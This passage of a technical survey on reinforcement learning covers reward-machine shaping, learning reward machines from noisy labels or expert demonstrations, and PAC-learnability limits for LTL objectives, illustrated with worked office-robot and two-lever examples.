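| halfway, holding it | −0.50 | −0.25 |

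The right-hand column rises at every stage, while the middle one penalises the empty gripper for going to the cube.

Cloete and colleagues tested these potentials with StructLTL, a system that, like DeepLTL, trains one policy to follow sequences of conditions to reach and avoid. They also gave StructLTL a better way to represent propositions with numerical parameters, such as positions. The table shows how much the potentials improved this version's results on tasks that end, averaged over ten training runs.

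| Environment | Success without shaping | Success with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| robot arm with cubes | near zero on almost all tasks | 76–97% |
| two drones | still far from its final level when training ended | 84–96% |
| four-legged robot among coloured zones | already high | little or no change |
| grid with radiation | already high | little or no change |

The gains appear where random behaviour rarely completes even one stage, as one would expect if sparse reward within a stage was the obstacle.

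Removing or changing parts of the method showed which ones mattered on the robot arm. Without the persistence labels, average success stayed at about 10%, and the agent did well only on a task that involved no cubes. With a fixed scale $k = 1$, the agent learned more slowly and ended at a lower success rate. Replacing the minimum and maximum with smooth versions made no noticeable difference. Cloete and colleagues explain that the condition with the lowest score changes over time, so the agent still gets feedback on all the conditions over many steps.

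How well the potentials work also depends on the learner. With LTL2Action, an older system, they led to slow progress on the drones and none on the robot arm.

The designer still has to provide the distances and the persistence labels. A misleading distance affects only how fast the agent learns, though it can make learning slower than no shaping at all. The method also assumes that the labelling function always correctly identifies which propositions are true, and a wrong label changes the task.

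## Learning the reward machine or its labels, from 2019

A reward machine's state depends on past labels, so one false label can affect the credit for many later actions. Suppose an agent steps onto bare floor and a faulty sensor reports coffee. The machine moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$, and the agent heads for the office without any coffee.

The office is four moves from this cell, or eleven if the agent fetches coffee first. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the table of values is already correct, the cell is worth 0.73 to an agent with coffee and 0.35 to one without. Q-learning now uses 0.73 instead of 0.35. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value of the move onto the cell rises from 0.31 to 0.49, which makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

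If the machine computes the reward from the labels, the agent gets 1 at the office for delivering nothing, and it cannot detect the mistake from its rewards. If a person in the office gives the reward, the agent gets 0, and the value of entering the office in $u_1$ drops from 1 to 0.5, even though entering is the right move when the agent has coffee. If a label is missed instead, the agent delivers real coffee while the machine is still in $u_0$, and so learns to go to the office without coffee.

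CRM spreads such errors further because it applies each label to every machine state. A false coffee reading corrupts the values for $u_0$ even if the agent is already carrying coffee.

A reward machine with a wrong transition causes similar problems even if all the labels are right. Since 2019, researchers have tried to learn the machine, the labels or both from experience.

### The smallest machine that fits

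In 2019, Toro Icarte and colleagues studied agents that can't see the full state of their environment, and they continued this work in *Learning Reward Machines* (2021). Such an agent must remember what it can no longer see, as well as its progress through the task. For example, a sign at the entrance may show which of two rooms has the coffee. Further down the corridor, the agent can't see the sign, so it can't tell from its current view which room to enter. A reward machine that records what was on the sign gives the agent this information.

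They call a machine perfect if its state $u_t$ makes the rest of the history unnecessary for prediction:

$$P(r_t, o_{t+1} \mid h_t) = P(r_t, o_{t+1} \mid u_t, o_t, a_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the agent's observation at step $t$, $a_t$ is its action, and $h_t$ is the full record of observations and actions up to that point. They search for a good machine by discrete optimisation, with a fixed limit on the number of states.

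Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, learn the reward machine and the policy together. The agent starts with a very simple machine and uses it to choose actions and update its values. If an attempt brings rewards that the machine doesn't predict, the agent adds the attempt to a stored sample of counterexamples. A solver then finds the smallest machine that reproduces every reward in the sample by trying machines with one state, then two, and so on.

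The office task without decorations needs two counterexamples.

| Attempt | Reward | Smallest machine that fits |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | | one state, reward always 0 |
| coffee, then office | 1 at the office | one state, reward 1 at the office |
| office without coffee | 0 | two states, reward 1 at the office only after coffee |

After the first success, a single state is still enough, because every visit to the office in the sample was rewarded. The agent therefore walks straight to the office and receives no reward. A one-state machine cannot give rewards of both 1 and 0 for the same label, so the solver adds a second state.

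The sample may still fit several machines of the same size. If the successful attempt crossed three floor cells and the failed one crossed two, a machine that rewards crossing an odd number of floor cells also fits. Toro Icarte and colleagues rule out such machines by deleting empty labels before the search. Other wrong machines, such as one that rewards two office visits in a row, fit the sample until the agent tries that behavior and gets no reward.

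A new machine would normally make the old values useless, since they belong to the old machine's states. Xu and colleagues identify equivalent states in the two machines and copy the old values to the new machine. Their agents quickly converged to optimal policies, while ordinary Q-learning and hierarchical methods failed to on many of the tasks, even after long training.

### Success has to come first

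The machine is supposed to help an agent that rarely gets a reward, but the solver can't find the machine without rewarded attempts. If every attempt so far has earned 0, a one-state machine explains them all. On the four-stage errand, an untrained agent would spend 10,000 episodes on average with this machine, which records nothing and so provides no stages to relabel and no progress to reward. The agent has to overcome the sparse reward by other means before inference can supply the missing memory.

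Learning is easier in tasks where each stage brings its own reward, because the learner gets its first counterexample after the first stage. It also gets information from failures that end an attempt, such as breaking a decoration. A perfect machine, as Toro Icarte and colleagues define it, has to predict observations as well as rewards, so unrewarded attempts can reveal part of its structure.

The smallest machine may also leave out the stages that would help most. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes an office that the agent can reach only by passing the coffee first. Every visit to the office is then a success, so the smallest machine leaves out the coffee. It predicts every reward correctly but has no intermediate stage at which the designer could reward the agent.

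### Labels that are probably right

Even an accurate sensor can produce many false labels if the event is rare. Parac and colleagues give the example of an office with 108 cells, two of which have coffee. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. Over 10,800 steps spread evenly across the cells, the agent is at the coffee 200 times, and the sensor detects it 198 times. On the other 10,600 steps, the sensor gives 106 false alarms, so 198 of its 304 detections, or 65%, are correct.

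The agent can allow for this by keeping a probability for each machine state instead of assuming that it knows the state. After each step, it updates this belief $b$ with

$$b_{t+1}(u') = \sum_{u,\sigma} P(\sigma)\, b_t(u)\, \mathbf{1}\big[\delta_u(u,\sigma) = u'\big],$$

where $P(\sigma)$ is the probability that the true label is $\sigma$. After one coffee detection, the belief is about 0.35 for $u_0$ and 0.65 for $u_1$. The policy takes the belief as an input, so the agent can, for instance, check for coffee again before it leaves.

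The update treats repeated readings as independent evidence. If the agent walks into a wall and stays on the same cell, two more identical readings raise its belief in $u_1$ from 0.65 to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect from this.

Noise also breaks the counterexample loop. A successful attempt without a coffee label may mean that the machine is wrong or that the sensor missed the coffee. A machine that explains every attempt would have to explain the sensor's mistakes too. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), the learner instead draws several possible label sequences from each noisy attempt and gives each one a penalty. It then looks for the machine $M$ that minimises

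$$\text{length}(M) + \sum_{\text{unexplained sequences } e} \text{penalty}(e).$$

Likely sequences appear more often in the draws, so they carry larger penalties. The learner looks for a new machine only when the current one has predicted the outcomes of recent attempts badly on average. This requires the agent to know for certain whether each attempt succeeded.

The drawback is that the learner can mistake a rare success for noise. Suppose an agent can finish a task at $A$ or at $B$ and has done each once. If ignoring a sequence adds a penalty of 5 and an extra transition adds 6, the learner gets a lower total penalty by ignoring $B$ than by including it.

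In the 2024 experiments, the agents used tables of values to learn three office tasks. When only the sensor for the first event was noisy, they often performed as well as agents given a correct handmade machine, after a similar number of episodes. They did worse on the hardest task, visiting four locations in order, when a detection was right only 80% or 50% of the time. When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, the method worked reliably only if detections were right at least about 75% of the time, and at 50% the runs didn't finish within 24 hours. The agent also discarded its policy and started again each time it got a new machine.

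The 2026 version replaces the tables with neural networks trained by PPO and adds three tasks in the water world. The results table covers detections that were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, again with noise only on the first event. The second method also learns a reward machine but treats every label as correct. The third has no reward machine and uses a recurrent network, which carries a learned memory from step to step.

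| Task | Noise-aware machine | Machine that trusts labels | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee to office | solved | good only without noise | never reliable |
| coffee and mail to office | solved | good only without noise | failed |
| four locations in order | solved, but worse at 80% | failed with noise | failed |
| three colours in order | solved | good only without noise | much slower |
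| red before green, blue at any time | solved | worse with noise | slower, but solved |
| four colours in order | solved | failed even without noise | no progress |

The failure in the last row without noise happened because the solver ran out of time. The comparison with the recurrent network is a little uneven, because only the methods with reward machines received shaped rewards. But on the coffee task, the noise-aware method reached nearly the same final performance without shaping, so shaping probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

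When all the sensors were noisy, the learned machine did better than the correct handmade one on the coffee task. With the handmade machine, small chances of false labels added up until the agent believed it had finished, which ended the attempt early. The learned machine slowed this build-up. The best machine for noisy labels may therefore differ from the one that describes the task correctly.

The circularity returns in longer tasks because the learner needs successful attempts with no label errors, which are even rarer than successes overall. At 80%, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, did somewhat worse with four and mostly failed with five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of a successful attempt with no label errors falls exponentially with the length of the task. For example, if four sensors each give a false alarm on 1% of steps, only about 20% of forty-step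 successes have no false alarms.

*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) tries to improve the labels as well. It uses a threshold to turn uncertain labels into definite ones, keeps updating its estimate of the labelling function, and restarts the search for a reward machine when that estimate changes a lot. This requires repeated visits to the same states, which are rare in continuous environments. Thresholding is also sensitive to the value chosen. In Parac and colleagues' tests with detections that were right 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but one of 0.9 rejected every detection and the agent learned nothing.

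### Doing without labels

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, remove the labelling function altogether. Their machines have conditions on the raw state, such as

$$5 \le x < 6 \;\wedge\; 5 \le y < 6,$$

in place of the proposition "at the office". The designer supplies only the form of the condition, here a box, and the number of conditions per machine state. The solver finds the bounds together with the transitions and rewards, using the same counterexample loop as before.

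They prove that the learned machine eventually gives the same rewards as the true one on every trajectory that can occur, if the agent sees all state sequences infinitely often and the learned machine's conditions can express those of the true machine.

In one experiment, a robot had to visit two inner offices in order and return to its starting point. On a 15 × 11 grid, the agents learned optimal policies. On a continuous floor of the same size, they learned good but not optimal ones. The solver's bounds there were off by at most about 0.002. A neural network given the last 100 states did much worse than agents with machines, even though 100 states should have been enough for the task.

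This task gives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for its three stages, so the agent gets its first counterexample early. The results may therefore not hold for tasks with a single reward at the end. Boxes also work much better for positions and velocities than for camera images.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, use neither labels nor rewards. They learn from an expert that already performs the task. If the expert behaves differently in the same cell after two different histories, the machine must be in different states:

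$$\pi(a \mid s, \tau) \ne \pi(a \mid s, \tau') \;\Rightarrow\; u(\tau) \ne u(\tau').$$

In the office example, an expert in the cell between the coffee and the office turns toward the office if it has already been to the coffee, and toward the coffee if it hasn't. The reward machine must therefore be in a different state in each case. A solver searches for labels and transitions that satisfy all such conditions.

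Histories of length $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ are always enough, where $|S|$ is the number of cells and $u_{\max}$ is the largest number of machine states allowed. For 16 cells and four machine states, that is 256 steps, and the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. The active version therefore queries the expert's behaviour only after selected pairs of histories. It gives priority to pairs for which about half of the remaining candidate machines predict the same state and half predict different states, so that the answer can eliminate many candidates.

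On a 4 × 4 grid with slippery moves, the expert patrolled four rooms in order. The active method recovered the correct machine and labels, apart from their names, in 96.6% of 30 trials, using histories of up to 13 steps. Choosing pairs at random left 378 candidates on average. Checking every history of up to nine steps also found the answer, but it took twice as long as the active method and needed about 25 GB of memory for the conditions, compared with 0.15 GB.

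This method requires an expert instead of rewarded attempts. It also requires the exact probabilities of the expert's actions after each history, which an observer would normally have to estimate from many demonstrations.

### Neural memory

A recurrent network can in principle learn what to remember without a reward machine. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested whether this depends on the reward structure. In their main task, the agent must find an invisible path across a grid. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so the agent should remember which steps were safe.

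They compared three rewards. The first is given only for reaching the goal. The second also adds 0.1 for each step of progress along the path. The third gives extra reward as often as the second, but for re-entering familiar cells. They also tested a bonus for observations that are new within the current attempt. The table gives success rates over ten training runs of 20 million steps each.

| Network | Goal only | Goal and progress | Goal and familiar cells | Goal and novelty bonus |
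|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 31% | 3% | 18% |
| LSTM | 14% | 26% | 6% | 17% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 44% | 2% | 34% |
| RetNet | 16% | 75% | 7% | 56% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 67% | 2% | 63% |
| no memory | 6% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

Frequent rewards helped only when they were given for the steps that the network had to remember. The progress reward did not help the network without memory, which suggests that it does more than point the agent towards the goal. The reward for familiar cells gave worse results than the goal reward alone, possibly because it encourages the agent to stay where it is.

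The novelty bonus helped some networks far more than others. It leads the agent to try more cells, but this helps only if the network can store what the agent finds. In a second task, where the agent had to remember a single object until it reached a junction, the bonus raised the GRU's score from 50%, which is chance, to 92%.

The invisible path task also shows a limit of inferring reward machines from rewards. The agent needs memory to find its way, even though the reward doesn't depend on the history. A machine with one state can reproduce the rewards, since it only has to give one when the agent reaches the goal. The loop of Xu and colleagues would stop at that machine, which keeps no record of the path.

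### Machines written by language models

Getting the machine from a description of the task also avoids the circularity, because it requires no successful attempts. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models, the large pretrained models behind chatbots, to write reward machines. *RM-VLM* (2026) turns descriptions in ordinary language into reward machines grounded in vision.

A learned reward machine can be wrong in its structure or in its labels. Krug and Neider's criterion is a suitable test of its structure, because it requires only that the machine give the same rewards as a reference machine on every trajectory that can occur. Comparing the two state by state would be too strict, since machines with different states can give the same rewards.

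The counterexample loop could also start from a machine written by a language model instead of from a single state. It would find some mistakes much sooner than others. If the language model leaves out the coffee, the machine predicts a reward for any visit to the office, and the first visit without coffee exposes the error. If the language model adds an unnecessary stage, such as fetching the mail, the machine is wrong only when the agent delivers the coffee without fetching the mail, so the agent must do that before it can discover the mistake.

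## What finite experience can guarantee, from 2021

An agent with the right reward machine and perfect labels can still be wrong about its environment. A transition that occurs once in a million steps may decide whether the task succeeds, and an agent that has never seen it can't account for it. This raises the question of how much experience is enough.

Researchers usually answer with a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. The designer chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a permitted chance of failure $\delta$. After $N$ steps of experience, the algorithm must return a policy $\pi$ such that

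$$\Pr\big[V^{\pi} \ge V^{*} - \varepsilon\big] \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $V^{\pi}$ is here the policy's satisfaction probability and $V^{*}$ is the best achievable one. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, a training run must have at least a 90% chance of producing a policy within 10 percentage points of the best. $N$ may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the formula and the numbers of states and actions. It may not depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know, so the same $N$ has to suffice in every environment of a given size.

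In 2021, Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee only if it is "finitary", meaning that for some fixed number $H$, the first $H$ steps of any trajectory determine whether the formula is true. The formula $c \wedge \mathsf{X}\,c$ ("coffee now and at the next step") qualifies with $H = 2$. $\mathsf{F}\,o$ doesn't qualify, because an agent that hasn't reached the office after a million steps might still get there, and $\mathsf{G}\,\neg d$ doesn't either, because a decoration might still break.

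The office task isn't finitary either. An agent can wander over bare floor for any number of steps without succeeding or failing. A limit of 200 steps would make the task finitary, but would change it to delivering the coffee within 200 steps.

Agents can still learn the office task, as they did in the experiments with reward machines. The theorem means that no designer can fix in advance an amount of training that is enough for every possible office.

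### Two levers

The proof uses two mirror-image environments. Suppose the office door has two levers. A pull usually does nothing, but with a small probability $p$ it either opens the door or jams it forever.

| | Left lever | Right lever |
|---|---|---|
| Building 1 | opens the door with probability $p$ | jams the door with probability $p$ |
| Building 2 | jams the door with probability $p$ | opens the door with probability $p$ |

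An agent that always pulls the left lever is certain to get into building 1 eventually, however small $p$ is, but is certain to fail in building 2. For any policy, the satisfaction probabilities in the two buildings add up to 1, because the pull that opens the door in one building would jam it in the other. So if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2, no policy can be within $\varepsilon$ of the best in both buildings.

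Until a pull has an effect, the agent's experience is the same in both buildings. Whatever policy it returns at that point, in at least one building it has no more than an even chance of returning a good one. All $N$ pulls do nothing with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the guarantee requires $\tfrac12(1-p)^N \le \delta$, or

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, this comes to about 1,600 pulls if $p = 0.001$ and 1.6 million if $p = 0.000001$. Whatever $N$ the designer picks, it will be too low if $p$ is small enough.

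Yang and colleagues extend this argument to every formula that isn't finitary. They show that each such formula has a pattern of labels that, repeated forever, determines whether the formula is satisfied or violated. After any finite number of repetitions, though, a different continuation can still reverse that outcome. For $\mathsf{G}\,\neg d$, the pattern is bare floor and the other continuation breaks a decoration. In their construction, the labels follow the pattern while the agent waits. One exit then continues the pattern forever, and the other switches to the continuation that reverses the outcome. Learning to satisfy the formula is therefore as hard as finding the right lever.

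They also tested 15 existing algorithms, combining five ways of turning LTL into rewards with three learning rules. In the two-lever environment, they varied $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. For each setting, they estimated how often an algorithm returned a policy within $\varepsilon = 0.1$ of the best. This success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but the rise took more samples when $p$ was smaller. A grid with sticky floors and traps gave similar results. The experiment shows that the number of samples these algorithms need depends on $p$, but the claim that this holds for every algorithm rests on the proof.

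### A separate problem from credit assignment

The theorem also holds for a learner with a generative model, which lets it sample any action in any state. Such a learner never has to find its way to the levers or propagate a reward back over forty steps. It also knows what an open door and a jammed door mean for the formula. The only thing it doesn't know about the environment is which lever does what.

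Shaping can't supply this fact because it adds no new transitions, and relabelling can't because it only reuses transitions the agent has already observed. The theorem would still hold even if missing memory, sparse reward and delayed reward were no longer problems.

Conversely, a PAC guarantee doesn't make credit assignment easy. For finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues use an existing algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs at most

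$$\Big(\frac{|S||A|H^3}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{|S|^2|A|H^4}{\varepsilon}\Big)\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

steps, where $|S|$ counts the product states. For 300 product states, four moves, 40-step attempts and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this is about 20 trillion. The true requirement may be far lower, but a guarantee of this size is little help to someone training a robot.

### Shorter tasks or more knowledge

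A designer who wants a guarantee can bound the number of steps in the task. Bounded tasks are clumsy to write directly in LTL, where "$a$ holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms, but several specification languages have shorter notations for them. SPECTRL, which uses task monitors, is one of these languages if the designer fixes the length of an attempt. The drawback of a bound is that success after the deadline counts as failure.

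Another option is to assume a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the probability of every possible transition. If a lever has done nothing in $n$ pulls, the chance of having missed a real effect is at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. With $p_{\min} = 0.01$, 230 pulls bring this below 0.1, and the learner can treat the lever as useless. This guarantee holds only if the assumed bound is correct. If a working lever's true probability is 0.001, there is still a 79% chance of seeing no effect in 230 pulls.

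*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) requires the designer to supply an $\varepsilon$-recurrence time $T$. This is a time long enough that, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the agent has settled in a region it can't leave and visited every state there twice. By then its trajectory shows how it will behave forever. Given $T$, the number of steps the agent takes with a poor policy grows only polynomially, roughly as $|S|^3|A|T^3/\varepsilon^4$.

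The ω-PAC algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and treats every action the agent hasn't tried often enough as certain to succeed. The best policy in this optimistic model either performs well in the real environment or soon leads the agent to one of those under-tried actions.

In one experiment, the agent had to keep visiting two cells of a small grid and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, and $T$ was 19. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the theorem's formula requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state before the algorithm relies on its estimates. The program took about 40 minutes and returned only optimal policies. The theorem guarantees much less, a policy within $6\varepsilon = 0.3$ of the best with 90% confidence.

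A designer who knows $p_{\min}$ but not $T$ can use the bound

$$T \le 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\big(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\big)}.$$

In this grid the smallest probability is 0.2, which gives a bound of about 22 billion steps. The true value is 19, so knowing $p_{\min}$ is enough in theory but much less useful in practice than knowing $T$.

A designer who knows neither can ask for a best-effort interval. Yang and colleagues cite a 2019 algorithm by Ashok and colleagues that runs for a set time and then returns a policy and the $\varepsilon$ it can guarantee. This $\varepsilon$ can be 1, which is uninformative, but the designer will know when that happens.

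### Why discounted reward can't replace the formula exactly

Discounted reward has PAC guarantees, which a designer could try to inherit by translating the formula into rewards. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) examines when this can work. It shows that, for the task of eventually reaching a goal, no discounted reward machine has the right optimal policy under all transition probabilities. Whatever the rewards and $\gamma$, some transition probabilities give a quick route that may fail a higher expected discounted reward than a very slow route that is certain to succeed.

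They also considered translations that may alter the environment, for example by adding an automaton state or a sink. These run into trouble because satisfaction probabilities can jump when transition probabilities barely change. Suppose a robot on a slope must never roll away, and it can either keep its brake on or release it. In one environment, the brake always holds and a released robot always rolls away. In the other, the brake slips once in a million steps and a released robot has a one-in-a-million chance of lodging safely against a kerb. The discounted values below use $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 for every safe step.

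| | Brake always holds | Brake slips once in a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the brake on: satisfaction probability | 1 | 0 |
| Release it: satisfaction probability | 0 | 0.000001 |
| Keep the brake on: discounted value | 100 | 99.99 |
| Release it: discounted value | 0 | 0.0001 |

A translation can't depend on the unknown probabilities, so it must be the same for both environments. To match the formula, it would have to make releasing the brake the best policy in the second environment. But discounted values hardly differ between the two, so releasing the brake would also be nearly the best policy in the first, where it always fails.

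Alur and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that no "robust" translation turns safety tasks into discounted reward. A translation is robust if any policy close enough to optimal for the rewards is also close to optimal for the formula. They state the same result for goal-reaching tasks. The proof covers translations that take a bounded number of environment steps for each step of the new task, and they leave the unbounded case open.

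The schemes for endless tasks don't contradict this, since the parameter settings they need depend on the unknown probabilities.

As with the patrol robot on the stairs, many owners would prefer the discounted objective and keep the brake on, because the brake will probably hold for hundreds of thousands of steps.

### Putting the discount in the logic

Littman and colleagues had already proposed a logic with this preference in 2017. In their geometric LTL, each temporal operator expires after a random time. The formula $\mathsf{F}_{0.1}\,o$ requires the agent to reach the office within a window whose length is geometrically distributed with a mean of ten steps. A distant event matters little because the window will probably close before it happens.

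In 2023, Alur, Bastani and colleagues objected in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that geometric LTL has no clear meaning when operators are nested. They instead studied a logic with fixed discounts, which gives each trajectory a value between 0 and 1. If the agent first reaches the office at step $n$, $\mathsf{F}_\lambda\,o$ has the value $\lambda^n$. If it first breaks a decoration at step $n$, $\mathsf{G}_\lambda\,\neg d$ has the value $1-\lambda^n$. "Or" takes the higher of the two values, and "not" subtracts the value from 1.

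They summarise what designers can compute and learn in each formalism.

| Specification | Memory for an optimal policy | Computing it when probabilities are known | PAC learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| discounted reward machine | finite | possible | possible |
| LTL | finite | possible | impossible |
| discounted LTL | may be infinite | open problem | possible |
| discounted LTL, same $\lambda$ throughout | finite | possible | possible |

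The third row is possible, even though learning seems harder than computing with known probabilities, because PAC learning only asks for a nearly optimal policy. After $\log\varepsilon/\log\lambda$ steps (230 when $\lambda = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$), later events can change the value by at most $\varepsilon$, so the learner can stop there. The proof shows that learning is possible but doesn't give a practical method, because it lets the policy remember every label seen so far, and the number of such histories grows exponentially.

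An exactly optimal policy may need to count without limit. In one example, the agent waits a random number of steps and then decides how long to stay in one place before moving to another. The best length of stay depends on the wait because the two goals have different discounts. With discounts of 0.9 and 0.99, the agent should stay about 69 steps after no wait, 127 after a ten-step wait and 203 after a twenty-step wait.

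This can't happen when a formula has a single $\lambda$. Alur and colleagues turn every such formula into a reward machine whose discounted return equals the formula's value. The designer can then use CRM to relabel experience for that machine.

But discounting changes the meaning of safety, because a robot that is certain to fail can score higher than one that will probably never fail. With $\lambda = 0.99$, a robot that is certain to break a decoration at step 500 scores 0.993, while one that has a 1% chance of breaking a decoration at step 0, and otherwise never breaks one, scores 0.99.

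### What the learnable objectives measure

Yang, Littman and Carbin had left open whether the objectives that researchers use in place of LTL are learnable. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), they answered this for a broad class. They proved that an objective has a PAC guarantee if, for every $\varepsilon$, there is a number of steps after which the future can't change its value by more than $\varepsilon$. This result covers discounted reward machines, geometric LTL and Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with two discount factors.

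For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the number of steps is about 230,000 with the discount factor of 0.99999 that Bozkurt and colleagues used for ordinary steps. The condition fails for eventual discounting, because a first visit to an accepting state is worth the same however late it comes. The two-lever example rules out a PAC guarantee for eventual discounting too.

The lever example also shows how the learnable objectives get their guarantees. The table gives the value of always pulling the right lever for the building. Always pulling the wrong one has value 0 in every column.

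| $p$ | Satisfaction probability | Discounted reward, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Chance of success within 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.917 | 1.000 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.181 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

When $p$ is one in a million, the learner still can't tell the levers apart after a few thousand pulls. But under the last two objectives, the choice of lever changes the value by far less than $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so even the wrong lever counts as nearly optimal. The guarantee is correct, but we can't infer from it whether the agent will eventually get in.

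A discounted reward machine for the office task therefore maximises the expected value of $\gamma^{k}$, where $k$ is the number of steps before the delivery and a failed attempt counts as 0, so it can favour the short cut past the decoration. With attempts of fixed length, TLTL maximises the expected robustness over those steps. Either objective may agree with satisfaction probability in a particular office, but a PAC guarantee for the objective doesn't show that it does.

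### Optimal in the end

Alur and colleagues also asked in 2021 whether any algorithm could at least converge to an optimal policy for every LTL formula, with no limit on how long it takes. In 2024, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* showed that an average-reward method can.

Another approach is to bound regret, the total by which an agent's policies fall short of the best during training. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) gives such an algorithm and compares it with ω-PAC on a grid. The regret-free algorithm updates its policy from intermediate confidence bounds, while ω-PAC doesn't update its policy until it has enough samples. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026), Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues note that a regret bound still allows infinitely many policies that aren't optimal.

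Their own method removes the need to know $p_{\min}$ by guessing it. In stage $k$, the algorithm assumes that $p_{\min}$ is at least $1/2^k$ and sets both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to $1/2^k$. The guesses eventually fall below the true $p_{\min}$, and from then on each stage has a valid PAC guarantee. Only finitely many policies use one fixed action per state, so there is a gap between the best value and the next best. Once $\varepsilon$ is smaller than this gap, any such policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best value must be optimal. As in the 2024 method, the permitted chance of failure, $\delta$, shrinks fast enough that the mistakes eventually stop.

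The method is for reaching a set of target states, but this is enough for LTL. The learner can work out from the possible transitions alone which product states make success certain, and then only has to reach one of them.

Palasamudram and colleagues also give a lower bound on the gap, so a designer who knew enough about the environment could calculate when the mistakes should stop. The bound is very conservative. For the two levers with $p = 0.001$, it gives stage 138, but the real gap is 1, so the guarantee already applies at stage 10, when the guess first drops below 0.001. An agent that doesn't know $p$ can't calculate either stage, so the 2021 theorem still holds.

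The experiments tested a version of the algorithm with practical adjustments on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each. The policies reached their final success rates early, at stage 2 in the median benchmark. In one benchmark, based on the dining philosophers problem, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the algorithm could not confirm this until much later, because its upper and lower bounds on the success probability only began to converge around stage 16.
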